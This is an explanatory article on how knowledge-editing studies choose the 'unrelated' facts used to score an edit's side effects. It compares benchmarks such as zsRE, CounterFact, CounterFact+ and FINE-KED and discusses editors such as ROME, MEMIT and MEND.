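# Which Facts Count as Unrelated When Measuring the Side Effects of Knowledge Editing

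## What an edit is and why "unrelated" needs a definition

A large language model learns to continue text, and during training it also learns facts, for example that the Louvre is in Paris and that gold has the symbol Au. Some of these facts are wrong, and some go out of date. Retraining a whole model to correct one answer would cost far too much, so since about 2020 researchers have worked on *knowledge editing*, a group of methods that change one fact in a trained model and aim to leave unrelated facts alone.

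That aim is hard to check because other facts may need to change along with the edited one. When a footballer changes clubs, a model's answer about the league he plays in should probably change too, but its answer about his birthplace should not. Measuring an edit's side effects therefore requires deciding beforehand which facts the edit may change. Researchers have defined unrelated facts in at least seven ways, from questions picked at random to facts that the model appears to store differently, and an editor that looks harmless under one definition can look destructive under another.

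### Facts, edit requests and three scores

Researchers who study knowledge editing write a fact as a *triple* (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit request keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) marks the replacement with an arrow: (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris → Rome).

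A language model takes text as input, not triples, so a tester must turn the subject and relation into a prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of") and check whether the continuation names the object. Many prompts can express the same triple, and an edit that works for one wording may fail for another.

Three scores have become standard. *Efficacy*, which some papers call reliability, is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer. *Generalization* is the same share measured on paraphrases of the edit prompt, such as "In which city would a visitor find the Eiffel Tower?" *Locality*, or specificity, is how far the edited model keeps its earlier behaviour on facts that the evaluator considers unrelated. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines all three as averages over test questions. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing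 for Language Models* (2026) measures locality as the proportion of outputs that stay the same on out-of-scope prompts. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) is more lenient and requires only that the original prediction be among the edited model's top five.

Without the locality score, a very crude editor would look very good. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned a narrow part of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on edits from CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false statements. The edited model scored 99.9% on efficacy and 97.5% on generalization but 1.0% on locality, which means it kept about one in a hundred of the answers that were supposed to stay the same.

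### How editors change a model

*Fine-tuning*, the simplest method, means training the model a little longer on the new fact until it gives the new answer. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve other facts, and Wang and colleagues list the loss of existing knowledge among its known faults. A variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves memory and computing time by freezing the original weights and training a pair of small matrices, whose product is added to a large weight matrix as a correction. LoRA does not by itself restrict which facts the correction affects.

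*Locate-then-edit* methods look for the weights that seem to hold a fact and then calculate a change to those weights. The best known is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They scrambled the subject's name inside the model, restored the internal states one at a time, and noted which restorations brought back the right answer. Apart from an expected group just before the output, the decisive states were in the middle layers, at the last token (word or word fragment) of the subject's name. ROME changes one weight matrix there, using a formula that adds the new association while disturbing others as little as possible. In practice, those others are whatever associations appear in a sample of Wikipedia text, so the method already includes a choice about what to protect before any benchmark is applied.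 MEMIT extends the idea to several layers and thousands of edits, and AlphaEdit is a later related method.

*External-memory* methods leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) built SERAC, which stores each edit as text. A small classifier estimates whether an incoming question is related to a stored edit. If it is, a second small model answers using that edit; otherwise the original model answers as before. Which questions an edit affects therefore depends on the classifier, which was trained on examples that people or scripts had sorted into related and unrelated.

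Freezing the weights doesn't guarantee locality, though. In Yao and colleagues' CounterFact test on GPT-J, IKE, which puts the edit and some worked examples into the prompt, kept only 35.6% of the protected answers, while ROME, which rewrites weights, kept 93.6%. Another family of editors, usually represented by MEND, uses a separately trained network to predict the weight change.

### Locality as an average over everything else

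Mitchell and colleagues define the *edit scope* as the set of inputs "whose true label is affected by the edit". Everything else is out of scope. Write f for the original model, f′ for the edited one and S(e) for the scope of an edit e. Locality is then the expected agreement between the two models over out-of-scope inputs:

Loc(e) = E [ 1{ f′(x) = f(x) } ], for x outside S(e)

The term 1{…} equals 1 when both models give the same output for x and 0 when they differ, and E takes the average. This measure compares the edited model with the original model, not with the truth, so leaving one of the original model's mistakes unchanged raises the score. However, common practice is to replace the original model's output with a preset correct answer, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*

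Nobody can compute this number because, as Wang and colleagues note, the space of possible inputs is enormous and perhaps infinite. A fair sample could solve the problem of size, as it does for pollsters, but an average over an unlimited set of questions has no fixed value until someone decides how much each question counts. Weighting questions by what users type would give a different figure from weighting them by the entries in an encyclopedia.

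Even a perfectly fair sample would be little use. Suppose a model holds ten million facts and an edit corrupts five hundred of them, all about Paris. Locality across all ten million would be 0.99995, and a test of two thousand random questions would most likely include none of the corrupted facts.

Benchmark builders instead choose a *protected set*, the facts that the edit must leave unchanged, and report agreement over that set. The set serves as their working definition of "unrelated". The formal definitions are little help in choosing it. Yao and colleagues, for example, describe out-of-scope inputs as those "unrelated to the edit example", which only restates the problem.

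The choice of unrelated facts can change a score substantially. In *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), SERAC preserved 89.3% of its answers on CounterFact when the questions concerned neighbouring subjects, but 33.1% when they concerned other properties of the edited subject. SERAC's classifier had probably learned to treat the subject's name as a sign that a question was relevant to the edit. A test using only neighbouring subjects would have missed this. In *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024), Hsueh, Huang and colleagues argue more generally that current evaluations miss effects beyond the chosen test facts. In their example, an edit that moves the Louvre to London also makes the model more likely to bring up Big Ben when a text mentions the Louvre.

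### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

The edit "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" comes from the project page for ROME, where Meng and colleagues report that the edited model completed a prompt about travelling from Berlin to the tower as if the destination were Rome. The edit is deliberately false because a model gives a false statement a low probability before the edit, so if it produces the new answer afterwards, the edit must be the reason. One might test the edited model on these eight facts.

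| Label | Test fact | Answer before the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Country of the Eiffel Tower | France |
| (b) | Height of the Eiffel Tower | 330 metres |
| (c) | City of the Louvre | Paris |
| (d) | Country of Rome | Italy |
| (e) | Tallest structure in Paris | Eiffel Tower |
| (f) | Time zone of the Eiffel Tower | Central European Time |
| (g) | Host city of the 1889 fair for which Eiffel's company built the tower | Paris |
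| (h) | Chemical symbol for gold | Au |

Which of these answers should stay as they are once the tower is in Rome? It is worth marking them before reading on.

Four of these facts are fairly easy to classify. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, its height, the Louvre's location, the country Rome is in, and the chemical symbol for gold would all stay the same. Meng and colleagues explain specificity with an example very close to (c), in which someone who learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should not conclude that every other tourist attraction is there too.

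Fact (a) looks just as easy, and most people would say that the tower's country must become Italy. But this follows only if we also assume (d). Someone who protects every fact about the tower except its city will keep it in France, and the tower can be in both Rome and France only if Rome is no longer in Italy. Either (a) or (d) has to change, and the edit request does not specify which.

The published definitions disagree on the same point. Mitchell and colleagues include logically entailed questions in the scope, so the country should change. In the formula of Wang and colleagues, the scope contains only prompts about the same subject and the same relation. A tower's city and its country are different relations, so the formula, read literally, requires the answer to remain France. The same survey also describes a score called *portability*, which is higher when the edit carries over to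 logically related facts. If both formulas are read literally, no edited model could get full marks on both.

Fact (e) has to change because the tower has left Paris, but the edit does not contain the new answer. The model would have to produce the runner-up, presumably the Montparnasse Tower. The question mentions neither the Eiffel Tower nor Rome, so an evaluator who looks for names shared by the two prompts would classify it as unrelated. Jacques Thibodeau tested a similar question in a 2022 post, *But is it really in Rome*, working mostly with the small model GPT-2. After the Rome edit, the model still completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower". That would count as a success under an agreement score, although the model now places the tower in either city, depending on the wording. Meng and colleagues had cautioned that ROME's edits run in one direction, from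 subject to object, and that the reverse statement needs a separate edit. Thibodeau asked which tower the phrase should refer to after the edit, but left the question open.

With (f) the trouble is of another kind. Paris and Rome keep the same time, so the correct answer is the same before and after. It still depends on where the tower stands: an edit that moved the tower to Tokyo would have to change it. If scope goes by whether the true answer changes, the time zone is out of scope for the Rome edit and in scope for the Tokyo edit. If scope goes by dependence, it is in scope for both. The model's reply cannot settle the matter, because a model in which the edit has carried over to the time zone and a model in which it has not will both answer "Central European Time". (A model that replied with the labels computers use, Europe/Paris and Europe/Rome, would change its wording while the clock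 stayed put.)

Fact (g) is probably the hardest of the eight to classify. If someone took the tower apart and rebuilt it in Rome, Paris hosted the fair as before. If the tower has always stood in Rome, then either the fair took place there, or a Paris fair had its centrepiece a thousand kilometres away, or the tower had nothing to do with a fair. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, call this the problem of many possible worlds: new information often fits several states of the world, and philosophers have no agreed way to say which is closest to the actual one. They add that an edit request usually arrives without context. For example, the input "The Space Needle is in" with the output "London" comes with no source, evidence or surrounding conversation to help interpret it.

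True updates are easier to grade than false edits because the evaluator can check what else changed in the world, which is impossible for a false edit. Even so, it can be unclear which facts a true update affects. Hase and colleagues give the example of a new Beyoncé album. The number of albums she has released goes up, and her birthplace stays the same. The number of songs she has written presumably changes, though the evaluator can't tell by how much from the album's title alone. It is also unclear whether the news has any bearing on the question "Has Beyoncé written a country album?"

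Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that the correct scope of an edit "may be unknown or ambiguous" and let the dataset builder define it by supplying, for each edit, examples of inputs that should change and inputs that should not. To include (g), the builder would first have to pick one of the possible histories of the tower. Leaving the question out is easier, but then the scores won't show how the edit affected the model's answer to it.

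## Randomly chosen questions and facts with the same answer

Most papers on knowledge editing still measure locality on one of two protected sets. In zsRE, the protected fact is the answer to a randomly chosen question. In CounterFact, it is a fact about another subject that shares the edited fact's relation and original answer. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's city, for example, a tester would ask where the Louvre is.

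### Random questions

zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is a question-answering dataset that predates knowledge editing. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, chose it because it included paraphrases written by people, which they needed to check whether an edit carried over to other wordings. They also required the edited model to keep its predictions on everything else, because a company that has already tested a model's answers extensively wants those answers to stay the same. They approximated "everything else" with a finite set of other inputs from the same dataset and called the share of unchanged answers *retain accuracy*.

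In *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which introduced MEND, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues paired each edit with a randomly sampled input. If the edit changes the prime minister of the UK, the locality question might be which team Messi plays for. They drew this question independently of the edit, so it was very likely to be unrelated. In tests on large models that had learned to answer Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, they took the locality questions from that collection rather than from zsRE.

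Meng and colleagues reproduce a typical record. The edit sets the year the Swiss tank Panzer 58 entered service to 1958, which is correct. The locality question is when the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike by Aboriginal stockmen in Australia, ended.

Questions like these can detect severe damage. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of BART, a small question-answering model, on one new answer, it kept only 67.55% of its other answers. It kept 91.43% when they fine-tuned only the first layer, and 98.73% when they used their own editor, KnowledgeEditor. With a version of KnowledgeEditor trained to limit changes to the weights instead of the outputs, it kept only 46.66%.

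A random protected set mostly detects general breakdown. An edit that corrupted a third of all facts would show up in about a third of the questions, but random questions would almost always miss narrow damage, such as the five hundred corrupted facts about Paris in the earlier example.

The early results on large models fit this account, but they have another possible explanation. Mitchell and colleagues tested four editors, including plain fine-tuning, on T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, and none reduced accuracy on random questions by as much as 0.001. They suggest that T5 may not have been fully trained to answer questions, in which case each edit also trained it slightly further on the task. The resulting gains could have hidden some losses.

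Mitchell and colleagues also use random inputs to train the MEND editor, penalising it for changing the model's output on a randomly drawn example. The editor therefore learns to leave distant facts alone, but it is penalised for changing nearby facts only when one happens to be drawn. A locality test on more random questions then measures what the editor was trained to do.

### General benchmarks

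The widest protected set is an entire general benchmark, such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The evaluator tests the model on it before and after editing and treats any fall in the score as a side effect of the edits. This test makes the most sense after hundreds or thousands of edits, when the concern is whether the model still works at all.

MMLU is even less sensitive to a single edit than a set of trivia questions. It has about 14,000 test questions, so an edit would have to cause a net loss of about 140 correct answers to lower the score by one point. Corrupting five hundred facts about Paris would probably lower it by much less than that. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical common sense, for the same purpose. Across five models and three locate-then-edit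 methods, single edits changed the PIQA score by about one point at most. The same models did far worse on the study's other tests.

A fall in an exam score is also hard to trace to particular facts, because the model may have lost knowledge or become worse at reasoning or at following the question format. The cause may not matter much to someone deciding whether to deploy the edited model, but an exam score is nearly useless for finding out which facts an edit disturbed.

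### How CounterFact collects neighbourhood facts

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact partly because they judged the zsRE locality score to be insensitive to damage. They argued that spillover is most likely on subjects close to the edited one, and a random draw from all possible facts seldom includes facts about those subjects. They collected the protected facts for each edit as follows.

1. Take a true triple, such as (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris), from ParaRel, an existing dataset that also supplies hand-written sentence templates for each relation.
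2. Choose a false object of the right kind, such as Rome. This gives the edit.
3. Query Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same relation and the same original object. For the tower, these might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées.
4. Insert those subjects into the templates for the relation and sample ten of the resulting prompts.

The edited model passes a prompt if it gives the original object a higher probability than the new one. For the Louvre, it must give Paris a higher probability than Rome. The test ignores the probabilities of all other words.

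In one record, the edit changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The ten neighbourhood prompts are about the headquarters of other organisations, including an airline, a football club, the Turkish Red Crescent and two television channels. Agricultural Bank appears in two differently worded prompts because the last step samples prompts rather than subjects. The neighbours are all Turkish organisations based in Ankara, but they have little else in common with Gazi University.

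Why should a shared answer make a fact harder to protect? Meng and colleagues expected such subjects to lie close to the edited subject in the model's internal space, and their own editor shows why this would matter. Let W be the weight matrix that ROME changes, k\* the vector that represents the edited subject at that layer, and v\* the output that makes the model produce the new answer. For any other subject, with vector k, their update rule implies

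change in output = (v\* − Wk\*) × (kᵀC⁻¹k\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here C records how such vectors vary together across a sample of Wikipedia text. The bracket at the front is the full shift that the edit causes in the layer's output for the Eiffel Tower. The fraction after it is 1 for the tower and 0 for a subject whose vector has no overlap with the tower's, as defined by C. If the fraction for the Louvre were 0.3, the layer's output for the Louvre would move by 30% of the tower's shift. A random subject would usually have a fraction nearer zero. The argument depends on subjects with the same answer having overlapping vectors, and the odd mixture of organisations in the Gazi record suggests that the overlap varies a good deal.

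The editing methods differed much more clearly on CounterFact than on zsRE. Meng and colleagues report these specificity scores, in percent, for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Editor | zsRE, random question | CounterFact, neighbourhood facts |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 24.2 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 23.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 23.4 | 70.3 |
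| KnowledgeEditor | 24.9 | 30.9 |
| MEND | 24.1 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 24.2 | 75.4 |

The scores in the zsRE column differ by less than two points, and KnowledgeEditor scores slightly higher than the unedited model. On CounterFact, KnowledgeEditor loses 47 points.

The choice of protected facts does not explain all of that contrast. The CounterFact edits insert false answers, which are harder to insert than the true answers in the zsRE edits, so an editor may have to change the model more. The scoring rules also differ. On zsRE the model must produce the correct answer outright, and the unedited GPT-2 XL did so for only a quarter of the questions, so editing could not cause it to lose a correct answer on the rest. A cleaner comparison would use the same edits and scoring rule with both sets of questions.

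Some neighbours may also be poor choices for a protected set. The two television channels in the Gazi record belong to the same state broadcaster. If an edit moved that broadcaster to Glasgow, its channels could enter the protected set because they share its original answer, but a reader might well expect them to move too. In the over-attention study, Wang and colleagues tried to remove such cases by having GPT-4 judge whether the two subjects were related. Their instructions counted two people in the same field as unrelated unless they had worked together or otherwise interacted.

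### The eight Eiffel Tower facts

A random draw could include any of the eight facts in the Eiffel Tower example, and the evaluator would then expect the edit to leave that fact unchanged. In practice, almost every fact in a large pool is as remote from Paris as gold's chemical symbol (h). But the procedure doesn't exclude the tower's country (a) or the tallest structure in Paris (e), both of which the edit arguably ought to change. The evaluator relies on such facts being rare, which is reasonable in a pool of thousands of questions, where an occasional mistake hardly affects the average.

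Read strictly, CounterFact's rule selects only the fact about the Louvre (c). It excludes the tower's country, height (b) and time zone (f) because a neighbour must be about a different entity. It also excludes Rome's country (d) and gold's symbol, which have neither the required relation nor the required answer. An edit could therefore cause a model to give double the tower's real height, or France as Rome's country, and still get a perfect score.

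The host city of the 1889 fair (g) is less clear. Its subject is not the tower and its answer is Paris, so whether it counts as a neighbour depends only on its relation. If the database files a building's city and an event's host city under one broad "location" relation, the fair is a neighbour and the edited model must keep it in Paris. The database's labels would then settle a question on which people could reasonably disagree.

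### Putting the edited statement in the prompt

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found that mentioning the subject can change the result a great deal. They used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in GPT-2 medium, a small model with 355 million parameters. When the prompt mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They called such edits "loud facts".

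CounterFact+ measures this systematically by keeping the neighbourhood prompts from the original benchmark and putting the edited statement in front of each one. Suppose the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. One of the original prompts is "The native language of Montesquieu is". The new prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right continuation is still French.

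They made single edits to GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT and FT-L, a constrained form of fine-tuning, but did not run MEMIT on GPT-2 medium. On GPT-J, the plain neighbourhood scores were similar, at 79% for ROME and FT-L and 82% for MEMIT. With the edited statement in front of the prompt, ROME fell to 33%, MEMIT to 40% and FT-L to 54%, putting FT-L ahead of MEMIT. On GPT-2 XL, the same change lowered ROME's score from 76% to 14%. However, FT-L's edits carry over to paraphrases much less reliably than those made by ROME or MEMIT.

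The unedited GPT-J's score also fell, from 83% to 63%. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledge that the added sentence therefore distorts the measurement, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words that have just appeared in the prompt. They still attribute the much larger drops for ROME and MEMIT to the edits. KL divergence, which compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt, supports this explanation. Adding the sentence increased the divergence far more for ROME and MEMIT than for FT-L.

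These models were already old in 2023, but the effect occurs in other models too. Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 1,683 edits, half from CounterFact and half from a set of false statements based on Wikidata. They call the result "specificity failure". The table gives the percentage of neighbourhood prompts passed, first with the question alone and then with the edited statement in front of it.

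| Model and study | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion (Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues) | 83 → 63 | 79 → 33 | 82 → 40 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion (Wang and colleagues) | 82 → 62 | 80 → 30 | 81 → 38 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion (Wang and colleagues) | 87 → 64 | 82 → 52 | 83 → 31 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion (Wang and colleagues) | 81 → 58 | 73 → 9 | 77 → 16 |

The two studies agree closely on GPT-J, although they used different collections of edits. With the added statement, PMET, a relative of MEMIT, scored between 7% and 40% across the three models. Editors of other kinds also failed on GPT-J, where MEND scored 5% and WISE, which stores edits in a side memory, scored 6%. MEND had already scored only 12% on the plain question, but WISE had scored 67%.

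### Attention to the edited subject

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier words to predict the next one. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head assigns weights to the earlier words. They argue that editing causes too much of this weight to go to the edited subject's name. In the example above, the model would attend too strongly to "Danielle Darrieux" and too little to "Montesquieu".

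They first tested which parts of the model transmit the error. They ran the edited GPT-J on the prompts with the added statement and recorded its internal outputs. They then ran the original model on the same prompts, replacing the outputs of six layers at a time with the recorded ones. Replacing outputs of the feed-forward parts, which include the weights that ROME edits, lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 4.59 percentage points. Replacing attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.74 points. The total drop in the edited model was 5.26 points, so much of the damage passes through attention in the middle and upper layers, even though ROME never changes the attention weights.

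They then measured how much each head's attention had shifted. For the most affected head in each layer, the shift towards the edited subject's last token had a correlation of 0.55 with the probability of the wrong answer. Adding up the shifts over all heads gave a weaker correlation of 0.43, which suggests that a few heads cause most of the harm.

A correlation alone would not show that attention causes the errors, so they also gave the edited model the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. They tested this on prompts with the added statement and on questions about other properties of the edited subject. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% in one test and by 90% in the other.

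ROME searches for an internal vector that makes the model give the new answer whenever it reads the subject in the edit prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search finds a shortcut, a vector that draws attention to the subject almost regardless of the rest of the text. When they ran the search on 100 edits without letting it exploit the attention weights, roughly half failed to reach a 95% probability for the new answer. Ordinary ROME also did worse on these harder edits with the added statement, at 9% against 16% for the easier edits.

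Their remedy, SADR, adds a penalty during editing to any head that attends to the subject more strongly than every head in the same layer of the original model. For ROME on GPT-J, this raised the score with the added statement from 30% to 49%, compared with 62% for the unedited model. The success rate on paraphrases fell from 99.6% to 96.4%. With MEMIT on GPT-NeoX, however, the score rose only from 16% to 18%. Excess attention explains a good part of the failure in some combinations of model and editor and apparently very little in others, unless the penalty failed to limit the attention in those cases.

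### An unrelated fact or a distracting prompt?

After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model may place the Louvre in Rome too, but only when the text before the question mentions the tower's new location. Two results suggest that the edit has not damaged the model's knowledge of the Louvre. Edited models still pass most neighbourhood prompts when the question stands alone. Restoring the original attention weights also shifts probability away from the wrong answer, even though the edited matrix stays as it is, which would be hard to explain if the edit had overwritten the fact itself. The edit has changed how the model uses its knowledge when the edited subject appears in the text.

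Part of the drop comes from the prompt itself. It gives the model one sentence about a mother tongue and then begins another, and a model trained to continue text may repeat the pattern. With ROME on Llama 3, the added statement lowers the edited model's score by 30 points, from 82% to 52%, but it also lowers the unedited model's score by 23. Reporting only the first drop would therefore attribute much of the prompt's effect to the edit. With ROME on GPT-NeoX, the edited model loses 64 points and the unedited model loses 22, so the edit accounts for most of the drop.

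Subtracting the unedited model's loss does not make the comparison perfectly fair. The added statement is false, so the unedited model assigns it a lower probability than the edited model does, and that alone may make the two respond to it differently. One could check this by adding an equally false statement about an unedited subject. If the edited model then did no worse than the original, the trigger would have to be the edited subject rather than false statements in general.

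The PIQA results suggest that putting the edited statement before a question can also disturb answers unrelated to the edit. With the statement, the unedited GPT-NeoX scored 76%, the version edited with ROME 73% and the version edited with PMET 65%. Without it, all three scored 77% or 78%. But on GPT-J, ROME made no noticeable difference with or without the statement. So a general benchmark can reveal damage from a single edit if the prompt mentions the edited fact, at least for some models and editors.

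These prompts belong in the protected set under the formal definition of locality. Montesquieu's native language is French regardless of any preceding sentence about Danielle Darrieux, so that fact is outside the edit's scope. The prompts also resemble ordinary use, since a person who has just been discussing the Eiffel Tower may well ask about the Louvre next. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues note, though, that they did not test conversations, and few users would repeat the edited statement word for word. It seems best to report results for the plain and prefixed questions separately, each alongside the unedited model's score. Averaging them would mix a test of whether the model still has the fact with a test of whether the added sentence changes its answer.

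## Facts that share an entity with the edit

A sentence about the edited subject can disturb a model's answer to a neighbourhood question, but that question is about a different subject. A more direct test is to ask the model about the edited subject. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one can check whether the model still gives the tower's correct height.

The tower's height is one of many facts that share an entity with the edit. For the edit (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris → Rome), these include other facts about the tower, facts about Paris or Rome, and any other facts whose answer is Paris or Rome. CounterFact's neighbourhood facts are a small part of this group, because they must share both the edited relation and the old answer. Of the eight test facts in the Eiffel Tower example, only gold's chemical symbol shares no entity with the edit.

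Random questions rarely cover these facts, and CounterFact's neighbours never have the edited subject, so both protected sets mostly miss errors on the subject's other properties, such as SERAC's. In the over-attention study, Wang and colleagues found that edited models tend to give the new answer to questions about another relation. For example, after an edit that moves the tower to New York, a model may also give "New York" as the tower's colour.

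### How FINE-KED chooses its facts

*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called FINE-KED to measure this kind of damage. Each of its 3,085 edits comes with one protected fact, which has the same subject as the edit but a different relation and object.

1. Choose subjects whose Wikipedia pages were among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month between 2020 and 2022, and collect triples about them.
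2. For each subject, pick one triple at random as the edit and replace its object with another one drawn from the same relation.
3. Screen the subject's other triples by how accurately GPT-J recalls them, with a cut-off at 80%, and pick one of those that remain as the protected fact.
4. Ask a small language model, Mistral 7B, to rate the similarity of the two relations from 0 to 10.
5. Label the protected fact easy (0 to 3), middle (4 to 6) or hard (7 to 10).

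The screening matters because an edit can't make a model forget a fact it never knew. Zhang and colleagues write that they filtered out the facts GPT-J already recalled, which would leave only facts it didn't know. But the unedited GPT-J answers 88% of the protected questions correctly, so they presumably kept the facts it recalled and dropped the others. That would also explain why GPT-J does better on these questions than the newer Llama 3, which answers 81% correctly.

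The similarity ratings divide the protected facts into 1,501 easy, 827 middle and 757 hard. In the examples given to Mistral, the similarity between a person's birthplace and spouse is rated 2, between a country's currency and capital 4, and between its head of state and head of government 9. Zhang and colleagues report that human experts largely agreed with the resulting labels.

The benchmark's main score is *relational locality*, the share of protected questions that the edited model still answers correctly:

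Relational locality = E [ 1{ most probable answer to (s, r′) = o′ } ]

Here s is the edited subject, and r′ and o′ are the relation and object of the protected fact. FINE-KED requires the correct answer to be the model's first choice, which is stricter than CounterFact's rule. If an edit to a doctor's employer made the model name the wrong religion for him, FINE-KED would count an error, but CounterFact's rule would count one only if the right religion was no longer more probable than the new employer.

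### Editors rank differently on same-subject facts

Zhang and colleagues tested the same editors on FINE-KED and CounterFact. The table gives their results, in percent, for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. DiKE is their own editor.

| Editor | Easy | Middle | Hard | All same-subject facts | CounterFact neighbourhood facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 81.1 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 80.9 | 85.9 |
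| Fine-tuning | 69.4 | 63.0 | 49.6 | 62.8 | 7.0 |
| MEND | 71.5 | 63.4 | 54.7 | 65.2 | 36.0 |
| ROME | 56.8 | 50.7 | 47.8 | 53.0 | 77.3 |
| MEMIT | 64.6 | 54.9 | 62.6 | 61.5 | 80.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 68.1 | 59.2 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 78.5 |
| DiKE | 72.7 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 70.6 | 82.8 |

ROME scores 70 points higher than fine-tuning on neighbourhood facts but 10 points lower on same-subject facts. Someone who chose an editor by its CounterFact score would reject fine-tuning and might pick ROME, which does the most damage to other facts about the edited subject. On GPT-2 XL, however, ROME keeps slightly more same-subject facts than fine-tuning does (49.5% against 44.9%).

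The two benchmarks use different edits and scoring rules, so their scores shouldn't be compared across columns. In a better-matched test, Zhang and colleagues paired each of 1,000 edits with one fact about the same subject and one fact that shared no subject, relation or object with the edit. They edited Llama 3 using fine-tuning, MEND, ROME and AlphaEdit, and found that the edits disrupted the same-subject facts markedly more than the others.

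The contrast between ROME and fine-tuning probably arises because they tie the new answer to different parts of the prompt. ROME makes its change at the last token of the subject's name, where the model's internal vector is much the same for every question about the tower. The fraction in the formula for ROME's spillover would then be close to 1 for all these questions, so they would all receive nearly the full shift. Fine-tuning trains on the whole prompt and seems to attach the new answer largely to the wording of the relation. This would explain why fine-tuning ruins the same relation for other subjects, and why its same-subject score falls as the protected relation becomes more similar to the edited one.

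*Relation Also Knows* (2024) supports this explanation with an editor called RETS, which makes its change at the last token of the relation. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, RETS beat ROME-like editors by over 30% on facts about the same subject that were added to CounterFact. However, protecting these facts made the same relation of other subjects easier to disturb. Without the constraints that tie its edits to their subjects, RETS scored 35% lower on other subjects with GPT-2 XL.

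Fine-tuning, MEND and ROME do worst on the facts labeled hard in FINE-KED, but MEMIT, AlphaEdit and DiKE do worst on those labeled middle difficulty, so the labels fit some editors better than others.

Some of the hard questions also seem badly matched to their edits. One edit makes "Angora", an old name for Ankara, the head of state of Guinea, and the model edited with ROME then names Angora as Guinea's capital. Another makes Amsterdam the head of government of Oman, and the edited model then names Amsterdam as Oman's capital. In both cases the new object is a city, so it fits the protected question about the capital better than the edited question about the country's leader. If FINE-KED contains many such edits, its hard-level scores partly reflect this mismatch.

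### Naming the facts to protect

One remedy is to specify which facts an edit should preserve. For each edit, Zhang and colleagues gave ROME and MEMIT three such facts about the subject to use when searching for the new internal vector. On Llama 3, this raised ROME's same-subject score from 53.0% to 62.3% and MEMIT's from 61.5% to 66.3%. But someone has to supply three suitable facts for every edit, and both scores are still well below the unedited model's 80.9%.

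DiKE avoids this by training a small network in advance. The network splits a subject's internal vector into a part that carries the edited relation and a part that carries the subject's other facts. DiKE then looks for the new answer by changing only the first part, and its weight update is

new W = W + (AᵀA + I)⁻¹ × ΔMEMIT

Here ΔMEMIT is the weight change that MEMIT's formula gives for the new target, I is the identity matrix, and A is the matrix through which the network reads the subject's other facts. The factor in front shrinks the change most in the directions that A stretches most. If A stretches a direction by a factor of 3, the factor in front divides the change in that direction by 1 + 3², or 10.

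DiKE has the best same-subject score in the table, but its training objective uses other facts about the same subject, so FINE-KED measures roughly what DiKE learned to do. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the advantage extends beyond the training data. On hard questions where both the subject and the relation were new to the network, DiKE scored 72.2%, far above ROME (46.0%) but only about three points above AlphaEdit (69.3%).

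### Later edits to the same subject

Updates to one subject often come in groups. When a footballer moves abroad, his club, league and country of residence may all change. Once the first of these facts has been edited, it becomes another fact about the subject that the next edit should not change.

CounterFact can hardly test this because it averages only 1.1 edits per subject. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) therefore built S²RKE (Same-subject Related Knowledge Editing) with facts from YAGO, a database that draws on Wikipedia and other sources. S²RKE has 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, with an average of 4.9 edits per subject and a minimum of three.

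A pilot experiment used MEMIT to edit GPT-J on the few suitable subjects in CounterFact. It kept the total number of edits the same but made one, two or three edits per subject. The more edits each subject received, the fewer succeeded, both on the original prompts and on paraphrases. The usual side-effect scores did not reveal this decline, because the neighbourhood score and perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text, both stayed flat.

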